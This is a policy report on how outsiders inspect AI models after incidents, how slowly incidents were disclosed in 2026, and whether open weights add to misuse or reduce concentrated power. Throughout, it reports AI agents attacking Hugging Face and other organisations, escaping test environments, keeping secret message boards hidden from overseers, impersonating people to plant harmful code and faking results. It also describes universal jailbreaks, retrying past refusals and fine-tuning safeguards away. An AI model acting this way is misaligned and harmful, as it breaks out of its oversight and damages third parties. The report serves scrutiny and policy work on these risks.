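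METR has asked for more access than OpenAI gave it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then METR had recorded 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

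### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) inspects models more regularly, usually before anything has gone wrong, and developers give it access voluntarily. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

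At its best, this access goes well beyond what a customer gets. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models from several stages of development, versions that the public never saw, internal security information and data about the filters that block dangerous requests (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways past the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. In July 2026, AISI reported early results from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

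A pre-release test is only useful for the version tested. When AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said other external testers had confirmed that this version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI had organised that testing itself, and Transformer concluded that the public had only the company's word for the result. To check the final version, AISI would have needed time for a second round of testing before release.

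AISI can at least sometimes publish results that embarrass developers. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. OpenAI had given AISI the model before its release, but the report came out 25 days after the rollout began, too late for customers deciding whether to use Astra in its first three weeks.

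Developers can also decline to take part. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Narayan's description of AISI's access was therefore out of date within two months.

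Anthropic has not explained the decision. One possible reason is an accident in AISI's laboratory. During 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by the earlier Mythos 5. In the most serious case, eWeek reports, an agent posed as several people online to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic later paused some external cybersecurity tests. But the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations received Mythos 5.1, which a general pause would not explain. UK officials suspect that American companies are becoming more protectionist.

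TNW notes that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so this may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI can still study Anthropic's model after release, but that is too late to help the company fix the safeguards before anyone uses them.

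### How long disclosure took

Outsiders can't investigate an incident that they haven't heard about. In 2026 the wait ranged from about a week to more than three months.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced it on 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
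| Agents in AISI's tests act against real people and organisations | 25 to 28 July | AISI published a report on 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government was told on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
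| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Confirmation came about 19 September | 111 to 141 days |

These delays include both the time taken to notice an incident and the time taken to tell anyone. Anthropic's three breaches seem to have gone unnoticed for most of the period. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity runs after OpenAI's announcement, according to TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. If the review began no earlier than 21 July, Anthropic found and disclosed the breaches within nine days. It said a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left test systems connected to the internet. The dates for the Medicare and Gemini incidents don't show when the developers first knew.

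OpenAI's delay was short partly because its victim, Hugging Face, had noticed the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed it.

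The count also depends on which event starts it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. By 26 June, agents had obtained full control of Artifactory and were leaving one another messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and erased the messages by switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory. It let the experiments restart on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. The public first heard about the secret messages on 5 August, 40 days after 26 June.

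California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow. For example, it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, which nobody has reported in any of the cases above. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it also does nothing to make a company look for incidents in its own records.

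### What open weights would have changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders would therefore not have had this model even if OpenAI had published the weights of every model it sells. Sol ran only about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

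The research model's weights would not have answered most of the questions either. A weights file doesn't change while people use the model, so it contains no record of which agent sent a message, stole a password or copied a database. The investigators reconstructed those events from messages and transcripts on OpenAI's systems.

| Question about the attack | Where to find the evidence | Would published weights have helped? |
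|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Messages, transcripts and network logs | No |
| Which warnings did the company miss? | Staff and internal incident records | No |
| Would the same models do it again, or do worse? | New experiments with the models | Yes, with a similar test environment |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Training data, training records and earlier versions of the model | Only a little |
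| Do the new safeguards work? | OpenAI's monitoring and security systems | No |

The third question is important, but METR could not investigate it properly. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With the weights, outsiders could have changed the instructions, offered the model worse temptations and examined its internal activity without asking OpenAI. But they would also have had to recreate the conditions of July. The agents could organise large projects because thousands of them ran at once, some for days, and shared one software store. Few independent researchers could pay for that. Letting METR run the model on OpenAI's servers could also have answered the question.

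AISI's own incident is further evidence that access to records matters more than access to weights after something has gone wrong. AISI was testing closed models but ran the agents on its own research systems. According to CyberScoop, its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July leaving those systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had the transcripts and could publish its findings the following week. On 23 October it followed up with its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack.

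Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also keep complete records, which is an advantage for testers, but those records cover only their own runs. If Anthropic had published its weights, the records of its 141,006 test runs would still have been private.

### Who can insist on an inspection

METR and AISI both got access to closed models because a developer agreed to it. In autumn 2026, only one of the main routes to inspection gave the inspector a legal right to see a closed model.

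| Route | Who chooses the inspector? | What access is guaranteed? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government tests | The developer decides whether to take part | None | The developer and the institute; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| Invited investigations such as METR's | The developer | Only what the two sides agree | The developer first, then the public after redactions |
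| Embedded evaluators | The developer, as far as the law is concerned | None in law | Depends on the evaluator's terms |
| Legal protection for independent researchers | Researchers choose themselves | What ordinary users have | Anyone, once the researchers publish |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and the model, including source code if the Commission requests it | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |
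| The White House accord | The developer | None that anyone can enforce | The developer; no enforceable duty to publish |

**Embedded evaluators.** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. METR's visits are the nearest precedent. A permanent evaluator might have seen the agents take control of Artifactory in June, instead of arriving more than two weeks after the attack. That may not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff investigated the July outage and still restarted the tests. An embedded evaluator would also depend on the company for continued access, so it could face stronger pressure than METR described. Neither company seems to have published findings from such an evaluator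 by the end of October.

**Independent researchers.** Many AI companies' terms of use forbid the attacks that a safety tester needs to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for it. As under the EU's AI Act, the developer wouldn't choose who investigates. But a protected researcher would still see only what a user sees, so could not have discovered a message board inside OpenAI's test systems.

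Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access through an API or by other technical means. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

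These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but they may not have covered the model that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one. European officials were also still relying on negotiation in September. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and did not have access to Mythos 5.1. The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of a closed frontier model by the end of October.

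**State laws in the United States.** Illinois's audits start in 2028. In April 2026, Transformer described an Illinois bill that would have auditors check whether companies follow their own safety policies. Such an audit would make it harder for a company to promise monitoring and then not do it, but would be less useful if the company's policy is weak. In other fields, companies usually hire their own auditors, so the audits' value depends a good deal on the rules about conflicts of interest, the records auditors can demand and what a company may remove before publication.

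Two California bills concern AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers would have chosen among the approved bodies, which could tempt those bodies to compete by being lenient. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. It would help a company or regulator check whether an auditor is reputable, but it would not give the auditor access to closed systems.

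On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" AI development. No court can enforce it. A company could hire a friendly auditor, keep the findings to itself or withdraw without breaking any law.

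The UK has not ruled out making pre-release tests compulsory. eWeek points out that a law would have to specify whether the tests cover only the model or also the agent built around it, with its tools, passwords and network access. The 2026 incidents are a strong reason to include the agent and the systems it runs on. OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared software store, and an inspector who tested a single copy of the model would not have seen this.

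## Whether releasing weights adds to misuse

Releasing a model's weights makes them available both to outsiders who want to study the model and to criminals who want to misuse it. But criminals already have closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools, so they could do some of the same harm without the new release. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models or the internet.

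Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals break into 100 companies a year with existing tools and would break into 110 with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk of the release is 10 extra break-ins a year. If a rival has already published a model that raised the number to 108, the marginal risk is only 2. The same model can look dangerous or nearly harmless depending on the baseline, so a claim about marginal risk means little without a stated baseline.

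### Six questions about one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six questions to assess the marginal risk of a particular threat. One example is attackers using AI to find software flaws. The table compares the paper's answers from February 2024 with the situation in autumn 2026.

| Question | Answer in February 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
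|---|---|---|
| What is the threat, and who would carry it out? | Lone hackers, small groups or states use AI to find flaws automatically | The same people, but models can now also write exploits |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Considerable, since attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Larger, since closed models have become much better at hacking, though developers block much of this use |
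| What defences already exist? | Layers of security, defenders' own searches for flaws, and rewards for people who report them | The same, plus restricted models for selected defenders |
| What do open models add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this | Strong results in tests, but little clear evidence from real attacks |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, because the same models help them find and fix flaws | Software makers can respond quickly, but their users often can't |
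| What does the answer assume? | That defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | True of selected partners, doubtful for many others |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of this threat to be low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without technical skill make such images, some of the models run on a phone, and users can easily get round the guardrails. Victims had already suffered clear harm. Publishing the weights is equally irreversible in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the threats and the defences against them.

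The researchers also complain that people treat different hacking threats as if they were the same. The distinction matters here because finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills, and the most worrying results of 2026 concern exploits.

When they applied the six questions to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. They say that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, but they don't say the studies were wrong. They also don't offer the questions as a way to decide whether to release a model, since the questions leave out the benefits of release and any dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

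There is still much less evidence of real attacks than of ability. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is the software around a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this case doesn't establish that published weights made a difference.

### What a developer gives up

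A closed developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and ban accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy that someone downloads and runs elsewhere.

People can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken the refusals by accident, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the change. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists prompts designed to get past its refusals, but pointed out that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

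In several tests in 2026, testers hardly needed to remove the safeguards on open-weight models. UK AISI describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by trying again a few times. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or biology tasks with possible harmful uses, that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

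Anthropic's researchers report similar results for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in autumn 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but none of these techniques worked on the protected versions of Claude. They also altered the model to weaken its refusals, and it could still do most of its normal work (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But AISI, CAISI and SaferAI do not sell such models, and they got similar results on earlier Chinese models.

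When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary users can't switch them off, so an attacker who can't defeat them may get more help from an open-weight model several months behind the frontier than from the best closed model.

Developers can't monitor private copies of a model or ban the people using them, but the largest models are hard to run privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so most people who want to use it will have to rent computers or go through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor some of this use by working with dedicated hosting companies, which know what models their customers run. This may only work temporarily for any given level of ability, because smaller models can later match it. In August 2025, Epoch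 AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model after release can add a filter or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

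### GLM-5.3 and fixes that users don't have yet

When a software maker fixes a security flaw, outsiders can often see the fix before users receive the update. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on the Firefox browser. It succeeded against six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Epoch warned Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about a previously unknown flaw that the attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of spending. Epoch cautions that better models might succeed against Chrome too.

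Skilled attackers have long studied published fixes for clues to the flaws they repair, but the model makes this faster and cheaper, since it needed only 12 to 48 hours for each release. An attacker who previously had to hire a specialist, or be one, could try this on many programs at once. The result doesn't show how many attackers would bother. It also suggests that software makers can defend against such attacks, without controlling any model, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

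Results for exploit writing have changed quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites Kimi K3's poor results on Chrome flaws in July and suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. Two months later, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the same part of Chrome, and it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, did so in 56. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may differ more on other tests, but Kimi K3's results are no longer a good reason to feel reassured about open models' ability to write exploits.

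### A laboratory trial and two experiments on models

What a model can do in a test is different from how much it helps a person. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly for biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices either to work with language models or to rely on the internet while carrying out laboratory tasks modelled on a virology procedure.

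In the language-model group, four of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices to finish.

So few people finished, however, that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation from those numbers, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the language models. A gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The language-model group also did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). A small benefit is therefore more likely than none,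 but the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

We can't tell from the trial how much the models of 2026 would help. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, so anyone could download a model about as capable overall as the best ones of mid-2025. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with them. The trial also studied novices, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain. And because the comparison was with the internet, it doesn't measure what open weights add beyond what closed models already provide.

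In August 2025, before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers tested how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing for the biology work and trained it on practice exercises for hacking, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous ability.

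Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, gpt-oss might have let people do slightly more than they already could with other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing it.

This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model because it measures what others could turn the model into rather than how it behaves at release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and another team might have found a better way to train the model, so the result is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

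Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and the company's score on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have given a poor idea of how capable fine-tuning could make it two months later. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, but some governments might.

Developers could also keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

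That makes filtering the most promising safeguard for open weights, because it doesn't rely on refusals that users could remove. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an agent with internet access might get much of the missing knowledge back.

The experiment also used models with 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3. A larger model might work out the missing facts from related ones, or filtering might work just as well on it. Filtering looks harder for hacking. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 got better at hacking by practising in simulated environments, and developers can hardly filter out knowledge of how programs work if the model is meant to write them.

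### The advocates' replies

Advocates of open weights point out that criminals and spies misuse closed models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

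Researchers at FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. This is strong evidence that keeping weights private does not by itself prevent misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a fair comparison with open models must use a closed model's safeguards as they actually work.

But because the GTG-1002 group used a closed model, Anthropic was able to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have seen nothing. Counting known cases would therefore make closed models look worse than they are, since their developers can detect and report misuse that would otherwise stay hidden.

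Released weights can help defenders. In July 2026, while Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators of a break-in have to examine malicious code and attackers' commands, which filters can misclassify as planning an attack. A downloaded model also lets investigators do this without sending stolen passwords or private records to another company.

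Z.ai based its case for GLM-5.3 on this need, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had already found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and detecting flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

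Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

Papadatos is right about organisations that depend on other people's software. They have to wait for an update, test it and install it without interrupting their work, and Epoch's Firefox result shows how much an attacker could do in the meantime. Delangue's argument applies better to the companies and volunteers who write software. They can run the same model on their code before publishing it, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Whether open models help defence overall depends on how quickly those repairs reach users, which better models don't necessarily change.

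Hugging Face's experience also doesn't prove that defenders need open weights, because a closed model with its filters switched off for trusted users might have done the same work. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer such access, but organisations have to apply and be accepted, so it is little help to one that hasn't registered before it discovers an attack. Small companies and volunteer projects are the least likely to have access in advance, and a downloadable model may be their only realistic option.

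**Models behind the frontier.** The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) favours open models but concedes that they are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw. It argues that governments should still permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also notes that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood. OpenAI relied partly on that understanding when it released gpt-oss two days before the stronger GPT-5.

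The lag does give researchers time to learn. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, governments and companies had spent four months studying Mythos Preview and knew roughly what a model with such hacking skills could do. But they had studied it under restrictions that GLM-5.3's users don't face. Knowing what such a model can do also doesn't remove the danger, particularly if the vulnerable software hasn't been repaired.

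A model behind the frontier can also gain skills unexpectedly. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai meant to train the model to find flaws and didn't intend its skill at writing exploits to more than double. The commentary's claim that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, before models got much better at hacking in April 2026. The claim may still hold for novices in a biology laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit, but it is hard to defend for hacking.

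The remaining disagreement is about who should have to prove their case. AI Frontiers argues for requiring evidence of harm before any restriction, because restrictions have drawbacks and many feared harms never happen. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before release, and warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open-weight models are safe. Since nobody can reverse a release, their position is stronger for abilities that could cause severe harm. The great majority of open models have no such abilities, and requiring proof of safety for them would impose a heavy burden while preventing very little harm.

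### Staged and delayed release

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing its weights at once or never. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that the risks are under control. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but is closer to this proposal on procedure, since it would accept a duty to have outsiders evaluate a frontier model and to document the reasons for releasing it.

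Z.ai tried a short staged release with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that selected security partners would get access first and that the weights would follow about two weeks later, after safety tests. Verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions through a separate programme. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI as saying he believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai could enforce the restriction on sensitive functions on its own service, but not on a downloaded copy with the same abilities.

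One purpose of offering a model only as a hosted service at first is to find out what it can do before its weights are released, which can't be undone. A few weeks may be enough for that. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July. They could run only some of their hacking tests, but these were enough to place the model well below the closed frontier. The hosted stage is useful only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the results are bad.

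The other purpose is to give defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little. The 4-to-7-month lag in hacking ability, which AISI describes as preparation time, already gives a much longer head start to anyone who can use the best closed models. Project Glasswing's partners used that time to find thousands of flaws, but a few hundred partners can't repair all the world's software. Organisations outside such programmes benefit only when someone else finds and fixes the flaws in the software they use.

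A developer could also delay publishing a model's weights until closed models have offered the same ability for a fixed period. If that period were six months, a model that lags closed ones by four to seven months would wait two months at most. If it were twelve months, the model would wait five to eight months. A period close to the present lag therefore changes little, while a much longer one makes the model considerably less useful and competitive by the time it is released.

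The lag is also an uncertain guide to when open models will gain a particular ability. By early June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on the Chrome exploit test about four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, but was six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's wider hacking index. A fixed delay would work better if it started when evaluators first saw the ability in a closed model and its length depended on how long the defence takes. Software makers can repair many flaws in a few months. A few months would help much less against fake sexual images, because Kapoor and colleagues found that plausible defences against them are hard.

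No developer can set the delay alone. If one company holds its weights for a year and a rival publishes an equally capable model after six months, attackers wait only six months. Releasing the first company's weights would then add little risk, which gives it a reason to publish too. Repeated over many releases, this reasoning can hide a large increase in harm. Ten releases that each raise the harm by 5 per cent over the last would together raise it by 63 per cent. Evaluators would therefore need to compare a new model with the models available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its newest rival.

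Governments have done little to coordinate such delays. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking risks covers certain closed models but no open ones so far. The EU, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, asks open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. Neither policy would have required Z.ai to wait longer than the two weeks it chose.

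## Whether open weights reduce concentrated power

Restricting open weights may reduce misuse, but advocates of open models argue that it also protects the few companies that already lead in AI. They expect models that anyone can download to lower prices, let customers switch suppliers, and keep advanced technology from belonging to a handful of firms. There is good evidence that open models are cheap, but it is harder to show that they weaken the leading companies.

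### Lower prices and a way to leave

Anyone with enough computers can sell access to an open-weight model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on the gateway OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The 16 companies had not paid to train DeepSeek-V3 and all sold the same model, so they had to compete on price and speed. Extra sellers don't have this effect on a closed model. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to cost less, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

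Cheap open models should also force closed developers to keep their prices down. Nagle calls them the market's "competitive floor". Du estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices for flagship models show no clear fall. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and attributes the later falls to competition, but the statistical test dates the break without identifying its cause. Closed developers also compete with one another, so the competition may not have come from open models. If open models did drive prices down, they did so mainly below the frontier, where customers had an open alternative.

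Customers also don't treat models as interchangeable. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Pro 2.5 attracted new usage from OpenRouter's customers without obviously reducing usage of other models. A cheap open model could likewise create new uses for AI without forcing closed rivals to cut their prices.

The argument that open weights make it easier to leave a supplier is stronger. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) recounts that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the GPT-3.5 access points they relied on. A company with downloaded weights can keep the version its software was built for and move it to a cheaper host. Moving to a different model is much harder, because teams tailor their instructions to how one model behaves.

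### What the $24.8 billion estimate measures

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. They searched 14 weeks of OpenRouter data from that summer for closed models with an open rival that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75 per cent on the science test GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00, yet customers used it far more. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen would save $1.82 per million tokens, or 91 per cent.

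The researchers then imagined moving all the usage of every such closed model to an open rival. Depending on the benchmark and on which rival they chose, total spending fell by 57 to 80 per cent, with a median of 70.6 per cent. To extend this to the whole market, they used an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they projected to $35.1 billion for 2025:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

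The result ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion with other savings rates and market estimates. All these figures depend on strong assumptions.

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| Price and benchmark scores cover what customers need | They leave out reliability, style and legal protection, and open models do worse on private tests |
| Switching costs nothing | Customers have to test the new model and adapt their software |
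| Prices stay the same after everyone switches | Hosts would need many more chips, which could raise their prices |
| OpenRouter's customers are typical | They account for about 1 per cent of the market and chose a service that makes switching easy |
| Spending grew exponentially during 2025 | The $35.1 billion is about four times Menlo Ventures' figure for the first half of the year |

Nagle and Yue acknowledge most of these problems. They think the fourth makes their estimate too low, since customers elsewhere are probably even more attached to closed models. The sum is roughly the value that customers place, knowingly or not, on whatever keeps them with closed models, and Nagle and Yue don't claim that all of it is waste. Customers have some sensible reasons to stay, such as wanting a supplier they can hold liable, and some mistaken ones, such as believing that an open model run on their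 own machines will pass their data to competitors.

The estimate weakens the competition argument. If customers won't leave GPT-4.1 for a model that scores higher at a tenth of the price, that model puts little pressure on OpenAI. Nagle and Yue themselves conclude that closed developers have kept meaningful market power.

They also calculated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is a better measure of what open models were already saving people, but it assumes closed models' prices would stay the same. If those prices would rise without open competition, the true saving is larger, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

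Customers have moved a good deal of their usage to open models since the summer of 2025, so an estimate based on that period may be a poor measure of what they would save by switching now.

Advocates' evidence also often comes from people with a stake in open source. Nagle is the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open source. His *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) summarises research that Meta commissioned when its own leading models had open weights.

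### Bond yields around model releases

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. The study covers 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren measured how yields on US government bonds, the annual return they offer investors, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

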